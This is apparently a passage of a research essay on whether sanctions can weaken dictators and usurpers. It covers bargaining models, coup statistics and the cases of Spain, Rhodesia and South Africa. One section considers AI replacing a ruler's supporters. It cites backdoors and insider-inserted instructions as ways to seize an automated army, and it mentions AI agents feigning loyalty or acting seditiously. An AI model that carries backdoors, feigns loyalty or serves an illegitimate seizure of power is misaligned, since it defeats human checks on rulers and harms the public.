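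Choi and Posner (2007), in *A Critique of the Odious Debt Doctrine*, worry that cancelling a dictator's debts would discourage useful investments. Suppose a dictator can borrow 100 for a power station that will bring in 150. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the public will overthrow the dictator and refuse to repay, the bank asks for 133 to cover its risk, and the project is still worthwhile. But the prospect of having the debt cancelled gives the public more reason to revolt. If the chance of overthrow rises to 40 per cent, the bank asks for 167, the dictator doesn't build, and the public goes without the electricity. Choi and Posner add that a dictator can claim to have spent the loan on the power station and the taxes on a palace, so it is hard to tell which debts are odious.

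This last point is weaker against a ban on all new loans, because nobody has to trace where the money went. Choi and Posner also observe that even the worst African kleptocrats used their loans mainly to pay off political supporters and finance the army. They count this spending as partly a public benefit because it helps keep order. But a sanction meant to make a usurper's supporters desert should stop these payments.

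### Sanctions on the people around a ruler

Asset freezes and travel bans on individuals are meant to change the minds of a ruler's supporters directly. They mostly fall on people below the ruler. In 2021 the head of state or government was on an American or European Union blacklist in only slightly more than a tenth of the countries under sanctions, according to *Targeted Sanctions Against Authoritarian Elites* (2026), in which Tsz-Ning Wong, Julia Grauvogel and Nikolay Marinov model how such sanctions work.

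The model has two players, a dictator and an elite. The dictator wants only to survive. The elite may be loyal, in which case it always serves, or strategic, in which case it does whatever pays best. The dictator knows how likely the elite is to be loyal, but not which type it is. Events run as follows:

1. The dictator decides how much power to give the elite, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
2. The elite serves the dictator, walks out or attempts a coup. The more power it has, the more likely a coup is to succeed.
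3. A dictator who is still in office faces a challenge from the masses. An elite that serves helps to suppress it, and does so more effectively if it has more power.

Sanctions hurt members of the elite only while they serve the ruler, because foreign governments take those who quit or rebel off the sanctions list.

A dictator needs officers with enough power to crush an uprising, but that power also lets them stage a coup. Sanctions make serving the dictator less attractive, so a strategic elite will attempt a coup with less power than it would have needed before. The dictator can prevent the coup by giving the elite less power, but then has less protection from the public.

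What the dictator does depends on trust. In the numerical example that Wong and colleagues use, the regime survives a mass challenge 40 per cent of the time without the elite's help, and 90 per cent of the time with the help of an elite that holds all the power. Once the cost of sanctions exceeds 57 per cent of what a place in the regime is worth, a strategic elite will never serve. Working through the example gives these results:

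| Sanctions | Chance that the elite is loyal | Power given to the elite | Dictator survives | Coup succeeds | Uprising succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% or 60% | 0.40 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Heavy | 30% | 0.13 | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Heavy | 60% | 1.00 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

A dictator who distrusts the elite gives it so little power that a strategic elite leaves instead of attempting a coup. This weakens repression and makes an uprising more likely to succeed. Wong and colleagues call this outcome liberalisation, though a successful uprising need not lead to democracy. The same sanctions lead a dictator who thinks the elite is probably loyal to give it full power. Repression then becomes strong enough to defeat almost any uprising, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the elite is strategic and takes over.

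In the second case, the dictator switches to giving the elite full power when the cost of sanctions is only about 22 per cent of the value of a place in the regime. A foreign government that wanted an uprising rather than a coup would have to keep its sanctions at about that level. It would therefore need to know how much the dictator trusted the generals, which outsiders can rarely judge well.

Wong and colleagues illustrate the two outcomes with Eritrea and Venezuela. Eritrea's leaders had fought a war of liberation together and kept wide powers under UN sanctions from 2009 to 2018. They faced no mass uprising, but high-ranking generals backed a failed coup attempt in 2013. In Venezuela, Maduro distrusted his officers, gave them less power and faced mass protests in 2019 and 2024. Both cases fit the model only loosely. Venezuela also had several coup attempts, which a distrustful dictator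 prevents in the model, and Eritrea is so closed that outsiders know little about how its leaders share power. The model also treats the elite as a single person, which leaves out how hard it is for real officers to coordinate.

### Replacing the elite with machines

None of these models includes AI, so any conclusions about it are inferences. If machines replaced the elite in Wong and colleagues' model, foreigners would have no bank accounts to freeze, and the machines would gain nothing by deserting the dictator. If the dictator were sure of their obedience, the best choice would be to give them all the power. In the model's numerical example, the regime would then survive 90 per cent of mass challenges, whatever sanctions foreigners placed on individuals. The dictator would not need to be certain, because in the same example sanctions on the elite stop having any effect once it is more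 than two-thirds likely to be loyal.

The bargaining example gives a similar result. The officers could demand 30 because they had a 40 per cent chance of winning. If an automated army reduced that chance to 10 per cent, rebelling would be worth 10 per cent of 100, less 10, which is zero, so the ruler could stop paying them. Even if foreign governments still blocked every import, they would have fewer people to turn against the regime.

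*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI would weaken two restraints that security forces place on a government today: they can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government or let others do it. Sanctions can probably get many officers to do no more than stand aside during an uprising, because that takes much less courage than a coup. Machines that replaced these officers would have no savings to lose, so the threat of sanctions would not make them stand aside.

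Automation would also make some of a ruler's other defences cheaper. In Oechslin's model, a regime that impoverishes the public also loses money itself, which gives it a reason to seek exile. If machines produced most of its income, the regime would lose less by neglecting its citizens and could hold out longer.

Loan sanctions would become weaker too. Jayachandran and Kremer accept that banks may lend to a sanctioned ruler who is likely to stay in power and repay, at an interest rate that covers the risk of overthrow. If that risk is 25 per cent, a bank that lends 100 needs 133 back to break even. If an obedient automated army reduced the risk to 2 per cent, the bank would need only 102, and a successor's ability to refuse payment would hardly affect the terms of the loan.

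The people who hold the passwords, update the systems and repair the data centres would still have leverage, and each of them might have more than a general has now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political subversion, backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders and cyber-warfare as ways to take control of an automated army. Foreign governments would therefore have good reason to try to win over the engineers. But a ruler can watch fifty engineers more closely than fifty thousand officers and, by Davis's reasoning, can easily afford to compensate them for frozen accounts. An offer of asylum and a new identity might sway them more than sanctions would.

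The number of people whose desertion would matter also depends on how much the ruler has automated. If AI replaces clerks and intelligence analysts but not infantry or power-station crews, the ruler still needs many people who could desert.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that machines would make authoritarian states secure. It argues that AI agents can only simulate loyalty and could act seditiously, and that automation would leave these states with many redundant and disaffected citizens. A ruler doesn't need sincere loyalty, though, only reliable obedience. Unreliable machines would be dangerous, but they would give foreign governments little bargaining power, because a machine that disobeys due to a flaw in its training will not start or stop disobeying when an asset freeze is lifted. Redundant citizens would have a grievance that foreigners could encourage, but they could no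 longer threaten the regime by going on strike.

Replacing supporters with machines would save a ruler the part of their pay that keeps them from rebelling, since a machine costs only what it takes to buy and run. But the ruler would need more foreign currency. Soldiers and clerks accept the national currency, which the central bank can print, though this causes inflation. Foreign sellers of chips and robots want dollars or another currency they can spend elsewhere. Benjamin Todd also estimates that a humanoid robot costs far more per hour than a conscript in a poor country.

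During the changeover, a ruler might therefore need more foreign currency than before, while still paying an army whose officers can see that the robots will replace them. Cutting off dollars at that stage would stop the ruler from buying the robots and leave in place officers who could still desert.

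## Statistical studies of sanctions, coups and the survival of rulers

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from about one case in three to fewer than one in twenty, and both figures come from the same list of cases. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the list for their book *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, whose 1990 edition classed 40 of 115 episodes since 1914 as successes. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed those 40 and accepted only five as successes.

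Hufbauer and colleagues gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions had contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so an episode needed at least a 3 on both. A partial concession can therefore count as a success, as can a case in which sanctions worked alongside military force. Pape's stricter test, as described in *Sanctions Effectiveness, Development and Regime Type* (Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti, 2026), requires that the target concede a large part of the demands, that the sanctions or the threat of them come first, and that no other explanation be more credible. He attributed 18 of the 40 successes to force, found no real concession in eight, judged that six were not economic sanctions, and left three undecided.

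Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about joint causes. If an embargo and an invasion both precede a surrender, Hufbauer and colleagues can credit the embargo with a substantial contribution, while Pape credits the invasion. Pape's count is more relevant to whether frozen reserves would stop a usurper without a war. But neither count measures whether the ruler lost office, since a ruler may concede to stay in power or fall without conceding.

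### Rulers who were already in trouble

Marinov (2005), in *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, used yearly records from many countries to test directly whether sanctions affect rulers' survival in office. Marinov argued that rulers give way to sanctions only if the sanctions threaten their hold on power, and found that rulers under economic pressure were more likely to lose office.

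Selection effects make these studies hard to interpret, because foreign governments do not sanction rulers at random. Suppose there are 200 rulers. Half are shaky, with a 20 per cent chance of falling in a given year, and half are secure, with a 5 per cent chance. Foreign governments sanction 100 of the 200. The table shows what a simple comparison of sanctioned and unsanctioned rulers would find in two hypothetical cases.

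| Whom foreign governments sanction | True effect of sanctions | Sanctioned rulers who fall | Other rulers who fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 shaky, 20 secure | None | 17 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 20 shaky, 80 secure | 5 points more risk | 13 of 100 | 17 of 100 |

Sanctions that have no effect can appear to double a ruler's risk of losing power if governments mostly impose them on rulers who are already shaky. If governments mostly sanction secure rulers, sanctions that do real damage can appear to protect them. Researchers can correct for this by comparing rulers who were about equally secure before the sanctions, but only to the extent that they can judge this from outside. The data show income, past coups and civil war, but usually not a quarrel between the president and the head of the guard. A foreign embassy may know about such a quarrel and time the sanctions accordingly.

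Rulers whom sanctions would badly hurt have reason to give in when threatened, so those who are actually sanctioned may disproportionately be rulers who expected to withstand them. *Hazards or Hassles* (Licht 2015) uses a model in which rulers facing threats, rulers under sanctions and all other rulers can start with different risks of losing power. Allowing for these differences considerably reduced the estimated effect of sanctions, and Licht concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

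Licht also stopped counting a departure as a loss of office unless it was a defeat for the coalition that had kept the ruler in power. This excluded 287 of the 928 departures in the data, including 45 of the 52 natural deaths and about a third of ordinary handovers. Otherwise, a sanctioned dictator who died of natural causes and left the same people in charge would look like a success for sanctions.

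Licht's result is the better guide to how sanctions affect the average target, because it corrects for risks that existed before the sanctions. Sanctions could still be dangerous for some group of rulers, even if this isn't visible in the average.

### Which dictatorships give way

A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which power rests with one person rather than with a party or the military as an institution. In *Dealing with Tyranny*, Escribà-Folch and Wright (2010) compared such regimes with others between 1960 and 1997, using survival models that correct for selection. Sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to leave office, both by regular means and by irregular ones such as coups, but had little effect on the stability of leaders in single-party and military regimes.

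Escribà-Folch and Wright attribute the difference between regimes to revenue. Personalist rulers depend on outside revenue to pay a narrow circle of supporters, while parties and juntas can raise taxes and shift spending towards repression and favours. They later found that oil revenue makes any kind of dictatorship resilient, which fits this explanation. It also means that the "personalist" category is partly a proxy for lacking other income.

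Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti studied concessions rather than survival. Their data cover 309 sanctions episodes from 1990 to 2018, including suspensions of foreign aid, which many sanctions databases leave out. Single-party regimes were 29 percentage points less likely to meet at least part of the demands than the remaining targets, most of which were democracies. Military regimes were 23 points less likely. Personalist regimes were only 4 points less likely, a gap that chance could easily produce.

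Their estimates imply that a personalist regime with an income of $5,000 a head would make some concession about 59 per cent of the time, and a single-party regime about 33 per cent. These rates look high compared with Pape's because they count any concession that follows sanctions, however small and whether or not the sanctions caused it.

Researchers agree that single-party regimes resist sanctions best, but disagree about military ones. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, whose classification most of these studies use, found juntas the most fragile dictatorships in general, because officers will give up power to keep the army united. Escribà-Folch and Wright found juntas resistant to sanctions. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti got the same result with Geddes's classification, but not with another. They also report that monarchies strongly resist aid suspensions, though their data contain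 only six sanctions episodes of any kind against monarchies.

Wealth had a clearer effect. Across all sanctions, each additional $1,000 of income per head lowered the chance of progress by about 1.5 percentage points. Wealth gave no such protection in the 83 aid suspensions that Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti could analyse. They think this is because a country under a trade embargo can find other traders who want the profit, whereas a country that loses a donor hardly ever finds a replacement. After Western donors withdrew from Malawi in 1992, its personalist ruler, Hastings Banda, sought aid from China and North Korea, failed to get it and called a referendum on multiparty politics within months.

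### Sanctions and the risk of a coup

Escribà-Folch and Wright counted revolts and assassinations together with coups. Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d’État*, studied coups alone, using data on 156 countries from 1972 to 2013. The data cover 5,219 country-years (one country observed for one year) and contain 183 coup attempts, 86 of them successful, or about 3.5 attempts per hundred country-years. Langer estimated how sanctions by the United States or European Union countries changed the chance of a coup in the following year, allowing for differences between regions and between years.

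When Langer controlled for economic conditions and coup history, Western sanctions were associated with a rise of 2 percentage points in coup risk. Adding democracy, human rights and armed conflict reduced the estimate to 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Langer treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The higher figure exaggerates the effect of sanctions because it doesn't account for civil war, which leads to both sanctions and coups. The lower figure could leave out part of the effect if sanctions are one of the ways in which civil war leads to a coup.

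The effect depends as much on the period. It was not significant up to 1991, but from 1992 onwards Western sanctions added 1.7 points to the yearly coup risk even with all the political conditions included, and 3.6 points in non-democracies. Over the whole period, the added risk was highest at the start of sanctions, at about 4.2 points, and fell by 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after about six years. Langer found no unusual coup risk in the three years before sanctions began, which is some evidence that foreign governments were not just sanctioning regimes that were about to collapse.

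Langer reports a larger rise for successful coups, 2.1 points, than for all coups. Successful coups are a subset of all coups, so within one sample they could rise by more than the total only if failed coups became rarer. More likely, the two estimates use different samples. The method drops regions and years that had no coup of the type being studied, which leaves a smaller and probably more coup-prone set of cases for successful coups.

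Personalist rulers again seem the most exposed. When Langer excluded them from the data for the years after 1991, the effect on coup attempts fell to 1 point and was no longer significant. But the effect also lost significance when Langer excluded single-party regimes, which are not thought to be especially vulnerable, so the smaller sample may explain some of the change. The data include so few coups that adding or removing a handful of cases can change an estimate considerably.

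Even a successful coup may not give foreign governments what they wanted, since it often replaces one illegitimate regime with another.

### How long coup leaders last

In *Even Generals Need Friends*, Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) examined whether hostile reactions shortened the time in office of leaders whose regimes had begun with a coup. They used events data, which record individual acts and statements by governments, organisations and domestic groups. International reactions strongly influenced how long the leaders lasted, especially reactions from powerful states or organisations. The study also found tentative evidence that the reactions of states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organisations afterwards.

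This evidence is closer to the case of a usurper than most sanctions research, which includes many long-standing rulers. It is also more prone to selection bias, because governments may denounce juntas they expect to fail and keep quiet about those they expect to deal with for years. If so, some of the apparent effect of denunciation on a junta's survival would reflect accurate forecasts by those governments.

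Coup leaders can also leave office by holding an election. Goemans and Marinov's *Electoral Reversals* (2011) covers 210 successful coups between 1960 and 2004. About 25 per cent of the coups before 1991 were followed by competitive elections within five years, compared with 74 per cent of those from 1991 onwards.

In their explanation, a coup leader chooses between holding elections and trying to stay in power without them. Suppose the leader values keeping power at 1 and the policies an elected government would follow at 0.5. The leader will then hold elections only if the chance of staying in power without them is below 50 per cent. Foreign donors usually can't stop a coup, which may be over in a night, but they have months afterwards to reduce that chance. If withholding aid cuts it from 70 to 40 per cent, elections become the better option. The prospect of having to hold elections also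 makes seizing power less attractive in the first place.

To test this, Goemans and Marinov measured each country's aid from the West as a share of its economy. Before 1991 the share had no consistent relation to elections. From 1991 to 2001, the yearly chance of an election was 12 per cent in countries with very low dependence on aid and 30 per cent in those with very high dependence. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the low end is set at two standard deviations below the average, which in the data as a whole would be a negative amount of aid. On their estimates, extra aid worth ten per cent of the economy would raise a 20 per cent yearly chance of an election to about 25 per cent.

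The timing strengthens Marinov and Goemans's case. The collapse of the Soviet Union freed Western governments to insist on elections, and it was not caused by anything coup leaders in poor countries were planning. Aid did not change on average after coups before 1991, but it fell by 20 per cent after coups from 1991 on. Marinov and Goemans write in Good Authority's *A Coup for Democracy* that coup leaders who depended on aid had nowhere else to get it. Still, there were only 43 coups in the later period, and much else changed in those years.

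The elections were mostly real, and after about three-quarters of them the coup leader was out of power. In the rest, the coup leader kept power and could now claim a mandate.

Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti's results seem to point the other way, since each additional billion dollars of aid was associated with a fall of 10 to 14 points in the chance of progress. But the two studies measure different things. Total aid is largest in big or strategically important countries, which donors may be reluctant to punish and which can manage without the money. A small country may receive far less but be unable to pay its clerks without it. Dependence on aid is the better measure of what a donor can threaten, and by that measure aid gave donors real leverage over coup leaders in the 1990s.

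### Deterring the next coup

Langer found that sanctions on a sitting ruler can make a coup more likely, but the prospect of sanctions on whoever takes over should make one less likely. Both can be true because plotters' gains depend on whether the country would be under sanctions after the coup.

The African Union has tried to deter coups with sanctions. Its predecessor adopted the Lomé Declaration in July 2000, which banned military coups and provided for sanctions on the regimes they produced. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counted 88 successful military coups in Africa from 1952 to 2012: 63 before 1990, 15 between then and the declaration, and ten after it. The average fell from about 1.7 a year before 1990 to 1.4 in the 1990s and 0.8 after the declaration.

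In a statistical study, *Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014*, Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016) attributed a larger fall in coup activity to the African Union's policy than to the end of the Cold War. The policy also deterred coups in countries where they had expected the organisation to have little leverage. They thought Pape's view that sanctions seldom succeed without a threat of force was overstated, but they counted military threats as part of the deterrent, so their result does not show what sanctions could do alone.

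By September 2017 Africa had gone two years without an attempted coup, the longest such stretch since decolonisation according to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation. A coup in Zimbabwe ended the stretch that November, and from 2020 soldiers took power in several countries, including Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. A deterrent that held for fifteen years and then failed repeatedly was either weaker than it looked or had become weaker. ISS Africa's *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?* favours the second explanation. The African Union did not treat the takeover in Chad as unconstitutional and kept silent when presidents in Guinea, Côte d'Ivoire and elsewhere changed the rules to stay in power, so plotters had less reason to take its threats seriously.

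In a 2025 paper, Hosoi analysed the African Union's response to every coup since 2007 and thinks it was more consistent than critics allow. The organisation mostly punished purely military coups and lifted the sanctions after elections or a civilian-led transition. It rarely sanctioned other coups. Whether Hosoi or the critics are right, a president who used AI to make elections meaningless, or a civilian who took over the state through its computer systems, would have been less likely to face African Union sanctions than an army officer who seized power by force.

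### Growth lost after a coup

Sanctions are supposed to work mainly by damaging the economy. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Aya and Tucker (2026) used data from 1970 to 2023 to estimate how much growth countries lose after coups. They gave more weight to years without a coup that were similar to coup years in life expectancy, trade, population growth, natural resource income and number of previous coups. Average life expectancy was 56 years in the coup cases and 67 in the others before the weighting, and the gap was less than a year afterwards.

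Aya and Tucker found that growth was about 2.3 percentage points lower in the year of a coup or attempted coup than in comparable years, and that the cumulative loss over the next five years was about 5 points. When they remove or cap the most extreme growth rates, the first-year loss falls to between 1.2 and 1.5 points. When they exclude countries that had another coup within the five years, the lasting loss disappears, so most of it seems to come from continuing instability.

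Other studies disagree about whether coups harm growth more in democracies than in autocracies. *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compared successful coups with failed ones, a good way to address selection bias because every country in the comparison had a coup attempt. It found clearer harm in democracies than in autocracies, where the effects on growth were imprecise and sometimes positive. Aya and Tucker found losses in both, with no statistically significant difference between the two.

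It is uncertain how much of the lost growth is due to sanctions. New types of sanctions came into force in 19 per cent of coup years, compared with 6 per cent of other years. Growth was 1.4 percentage points lower in coup years without financial sanctions and 4.3 points lower in coup years with them. Aya and Tucker estimated these figures with a simple regression, without the weighting they used for their main result, and much of the gap could come from other differences between the coups with financial sanctions and those without.

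The same figures give a reason to doubt that sanctions caused all of the loss. Arms embargoes were associated with an additional loss of 5 points, more than the 4.3 points for trade sanctions, even though an arms embargo hardly affects ordinary business. It seems more likely that foreign governments impose arms embargoes after violent coups, and that the violence causes much of the loss. If so, the same is probably true to some degree of financial sanctions.

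It is also unclear whether the ruler bears the loss. Tax revenue and current government spending, both measured as shares of the economy, did not change significantly in coup years, while government investment fell. A regime that kept paying its soldiers but stopped building roads would produce those figures. Much of the remaining loss fell on private investment and household consumption, which is consistent with the models in which rulers pass the cost of sanctions on to the public.

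### A ruler unlike those in the data

The countries in these studies are mostly poor. In Aya and Tucker's data, income averaged $2,930 a head in coup cases and $12,170 in the others. Portela and Mora-Sanguinetti found that wealth protects a regime from sanctions, so a state made rich by AI should be harder to coerce, though how much harder is a guess. A linear extrapolation of their estimate would give a personalist regime no chance of conceding above about $43,000 a head, but the estimate should not be extended that far. A state made rich by AI would also receive no aid, which was the source of donors' leverage in Goemans and Marinov's account.

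More seriously, the finding that personalist rulers are the most vulnerable to sanctions may not apply to someone who seized a state with AI, even though that person would be a personalist ruler by definition. Past personalist rulers also stayed in power by paying a small group of people who could turn on them. Personalist rule and these payments always occur together in the data, so no statistical method can separate their effects. If the vulnerability comes from the payments, as Escribà-Folch and Wright argue, it would shrink as machines replaced the people being paid. Oil states are perhaps the nearest precedent, since their rulers have money that does not depend on anyone's cooperation at home, and sanctions did not destabilise them whatever kind of dictatorship they ran.

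Likewise, Langer's coup estimates describe how often officers and politicians act against a ruler under sanctions, so they provide no evidence about a government in which few people are in a position to act.

Langer found no effect before 1991 and a marked one afterwards, as did Goemans and Marinov. The kinds of ruler and army were the same in both periods, but foreign governments had changed their behaviour. Goemans and Marinov ended their main analysis in 2001, partly because China was becoming an alternative source of money. If the collapse of the Soviet Union could alter the results that much, replacing a government's workforce with AI could alter them at least as much.

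The estimates should apply best to the changeover, when a ruler still has to both pay officers and import machines. Aya and Tucker find that investment growth was 14 percentage points lower in coup years than in comparable years, and import growth was 5.5 points lower. A government that needed to buy data centres and robots quickly would be hurt more by this slowdown than most past juntas were, unless it gave those purchases first claim on its remaining foreign currency.

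## Four twentieth-century regimes that were cut off: Spain, Rhodesia, South Africa and Haiti

The histories of four twentieth-century governments that outsiders tried to isolate show what a regime loses first, how it replaces the loss, and what else is going wrong when it gives way. Statistical averages leave out these details. Rhodesia's government and Haiti's junta were illegitimate. General Francisco Franco came to rule Spain by winning a civil war that his side had started with a coup, and South Africa's white government was lawful under its own constitution.

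### Spain gives up self-sufficiency

Franco won the civil war in 1939 with German and Italian help, so the victors of the Second World War wanted little to do with his government. France closed its border with Spain in 1946. That December, the United Nations General Assembly excluded Spain from UN agencies and recommended that members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid. Spain also received nothing from the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped rebuild Western Europe. But the UN did not order a trade embargo, and Argentina kept an ambassador in Madrid and sold Spain wheat on credit. France reopened the border in February 1948, and the UN withdrew its recommendation in 1950.

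Much of Spain's isolation was Franco's own policy. His government wanted autarky, and *Autarky in Franco's Spain* (Campos, Reggio and Timini, 2023) describes how it restricted trade. Importers needed licences, and officials turned down 75 to 85 per cent of import requests each year from 1951 to 1958. Private citizens could go to prison for up to three years for holding foreign currency. Exporters had to sell the foreign currency they earned at a poor official rate. If a dollar was worth 40 pesetas on the black market and the state paid an orange grower only 20, the grower had less reason to export. Spain then earned fewer dollars, so the government had to restrict imports even more.

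Campos and colleagues estimated how closed this made the economy. Their model explains trade between countries by each country's circumstances and by distance, language, shared borders and colonial ties. It also includes a coefficient for Spain in each year, θ, which multiplies Spain's foreign trade by e^θ compared with a typical country's. Before 1959 θ was about −1.2, so Spain traded about 70 per cent less than a typical country would have, and was about as closed as the average communist state in Europe.

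They put the total cost from 1948 to 1975 at more than 20 per cent of one year's consumption. That is less than 1 per cent a year, which seems low for a policy that kept out so much machinery. The model counts what consumers lost each year because of trade barriers, but not the economic growth the country lost, so the full cost was probably higher.

American money eased the shortage of dollars for a time. Under the 1953 Pact of Madrid, the United States gave Spain aid and loans in return for air and naval bases. French companies also worked with Spain's state industrial group during the autarky years, according to *Foreign Assistance to a "Closed Economy"*. But Spain's reserves soon ran down again, and by 1959 it could barely pay for its imports.

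The government responded with the Stabilisation Plan of July 1959. It devalued the peseta by 43 per cent, replaced several exchange rates with one and let in foreign investors. Loans from the United States and the International Monetary Fund supported the plan. The share of imports that needed no licence rose from 40 per cent in 1960 to 71 per cent in 1966. Spain's economy was still more closed than those of Portugal or Greece, but its growth accelerated.

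Franco gave up self-sufficiency and stayed in power until he died in 1975. The diplomatic boycott had ended without much political change in Spain, largely because the Cold War made the country useful to the United States. The reserve crisis changed government policy more than the boycott did, but only on economic matters. The lenders wanted Spain to cover its own expenses and did not require elections.

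### Rhodesia prepares for sanctions

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony in which about 220,000 white settlers governed more than four million Africans. On 11 November 1965 its prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to avoid majority rule. Within hours the UN General Assembly condemned the declaration by 107 votes to two, according to the United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*. South Africa and Portugal voted against the condemnation, but they never recognised Rhodesia as a state either.

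Britain froze Rhodesian assets in London, stopped buying the colony's tobacco and expelled it from the sterling area, a group of countries that kept their reserves in pounds. In December 1966 the Security Council made economic sanctions mandatory for all UN members for the first time, banning 90 per cent of Rhodesia's exports (Time, *United Nations*). In May 1968 it extended the ban to almost all trade.

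The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected Rhodesia's economy to collapse in "weeks rather than months". Mlambo (2005) points out in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia* that this was a reasonable forecast. Exports made up about 40 per cent of national income, tobacco made up about 30 per cent of exports, and Britain supplied about 30 per cent of imports. Rhodesia also had no coast and no oil.

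But Wilson had threatened sanctions more than a year before they began. Before declaring independence, Smith's government sold the year's tobacco crop, stocked up on petrol and moved more than half of its foreign reserves out of London and Switzerland. It then stopped repaying more than £160 million of loans that Britain had guaranteed. Rhodesia normally paid more to Britain each year than it received, so breaking off financial relations helped Rhodesia at first. A government that plans to freeze a ruler's reserves therefore does better not to announce it beforehand, and has to consider the ruler's debts as well as assets.

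Exports were worth £142 million in 1965. Gwande (2025) calculates in *'Propping up the rebellion'* that sanctions had cut them by £62 million, or 44 per cent, by the end of 1966. Sales outside southern Africa fell from £82 million to £30 million, while sales within the region fell only from £60 million to £50 million.

South Africa and Portugal, which ruled neighbouring Mozambique, kept their railways and ports open to Rhodesia. Exporters used false certificates of origin to pass off Rhodesian goods as South African or Mozambican. Oil companies sold fuel to independent dealers in South Africa, who sold it on to Rhodesia's state purchasing agency. The Royal Navy patrolled the approaches to Beira, a port in Mozambique, to stop oil deliveries, so the oil went through Lourenço Marques instead.

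Firms from countries that supported the sanctions also helped Rhodesia. In 1978 the Security Council's sanctions committee listed 593 companies that had allegedly broken the sanctions, 444 of them British. From 1972 American law allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome, because the main alternative supplier was the Soviet Union.

### What Rhodesia could make at home

The Rhodesian government also replaced imports with local goods. It issued import licences only for goods that no local firm made, and paid farmers to switch from tobacco to wheat, cotton and other crops. About a quarter of industrial capacity had been idle in 1965, so factories could produce more without much new investment. The number of products they made rose from 602 in 1963 to 3,837 in 1970, and manufacturing output grew by 88 per cent between 1965 and 1975. The economy grew by about 8 per cent a year from 1967 to 1974.

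Hoogvelt and Child (1973) thought the blockade had helped Rhodesia to industrialise because it was imperfect. An imperfect blockade works somewhat like a high tariff. It makes foreign shoes too expensive to compete with local ones, but factory owners who really need a foreign machine can still get one. But rising demand at home accounted for about 61 per cent of the growth in manufacturing between 1964 and 1978, while replacing imports accounted for only about 30 per cent.

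Rhodesia could make more consumer goods, but this expansion still depended on foreign machinery, technology and capital, and sanctions made all three scarce. The damage took a decade to show. By the mid-1970s Rhodesia's machines were wearing out and it could not get spare parts. Oil became much more expensive after 1973, and Rhodesia also had to pay smugglers' mark-ups. Between 1975 and 1978 output fell by more than 12 per cent and income per head by 20 per cent.

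### How much credit sanctions deserve

The economy began to shrink just as the war got worse. African nationalist guerrillas had started a more effective campaign in December 1972. Mozambique became independent in 1975 under a movement that supported the guerrillas, and it closed its border to Rhodesian trade in 1976. Rhodesia lost its shortest routes to the sea and now had to defend a long eastern front. Because Mozambique's independence both tightened the embargo and widened the war, there is no good way to separate the effects of the embargo from those of the war.

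The war used up money and men. Defence spending rose from 25 per cent of the budget in 1975 to 40 per cent in 1978. By then the army was calling up white men aged 18 to 38 for up to half the year, which took them away from farms and factories. Many left the country instead. In 1978 about 13,700 more white people left than arrived, out of a white population of fewer than 300,000.

Rhodesia was also losing the support of South Africa, its main helper. South Africa reduced oil deliveries to Rhodesia in 1974, when Arab states embargoed its own supply, and later imposed sanctions to force Smith to negotiate. In late 1979, talks at Lancaster House in London produced an agreement on majority rule, fourteen years after Smith's declaration.

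Mlambo concludes that sanctions were a significant cause of the settlement, though not the most important one. An economist at Rhodesia's agricultural marketing authority estimated that income per head in 1979 would have been 42 per cent higher without sanctions, but that loss is hard to separate from the effects of the war and of expensive oil. A 1970 CIA memorandum, *The Republic of Rhodesia*, was written to explain why four years of sanctions had failed. Sanctions might have continued to fail if Mozambique had remained Portuguese.

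Smith wrote in his memoirs that he agreed to talks because the guerrillas were winning support among the African population and because Western governments would not recognise Rhodesia's independence for fear of antagonising African states. He did not give the shortage of goods as a reason. A politician's memoirs are weak evidence, but neither smugglers nor local factories could supply recognition. Smith had tried to obtain it in 1978 by bringing moderate African leaders into government, but other countries still refused.

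### South Africa's bankers stop lending

South Africa had a much larger economy than Rhodesia and had borrowed heavily abroad to develop it. By 1985 it owed foreigners about $24 billion, most of it due within a year. Borrowers had expected to renew these loans. A bank can finance a ten-year project with a series of one-year foreign loans, but if lenders stop renewing them, it has to repay the whole sum in foreign currency at once.

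Hirsch (1989), in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis*, traces how the lenders stopped:

1. On 20 July 1985, after ten months of unrest, the government declared a state of emergency in 36 districts.
2. On 31 July Chase Manhattan, an American bank, announced that it would not renew short-term loans to South Africa. Other American banks followed in August, and then British ones.
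3. On 15 August President P. W. Botha made a speech that offered black South Africans no concessions. The rand fell by 20 per cent the next morning.
4. On 27 August the government closed the stock and currency markets.
5. On 2 September it suspended repayment of about $10 billion of short-term debt.

No government had ordered Chase to act. Hirsch thinks that the banks mainly feared losing their money, but that political campaigns in the United States help explain why American banks moved first. The American law that banned certain new loans came more than a year later, in October 1986.

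A default on this scale could have ended South Africa's foreign trade. The government prevented this by leaving trade credits out of the standstill. These are mostly short loans that let importers pay for goods after receiving them, and they financed most of the country's $10–12 billion of annual trade. Most banks that stopped other lending kept providing trade credits. A senior finance official said that exclusion from the world's payment systems "would put us on a barter system overnight". South Africa lost access to other loans, but its banks could still pay for imports.

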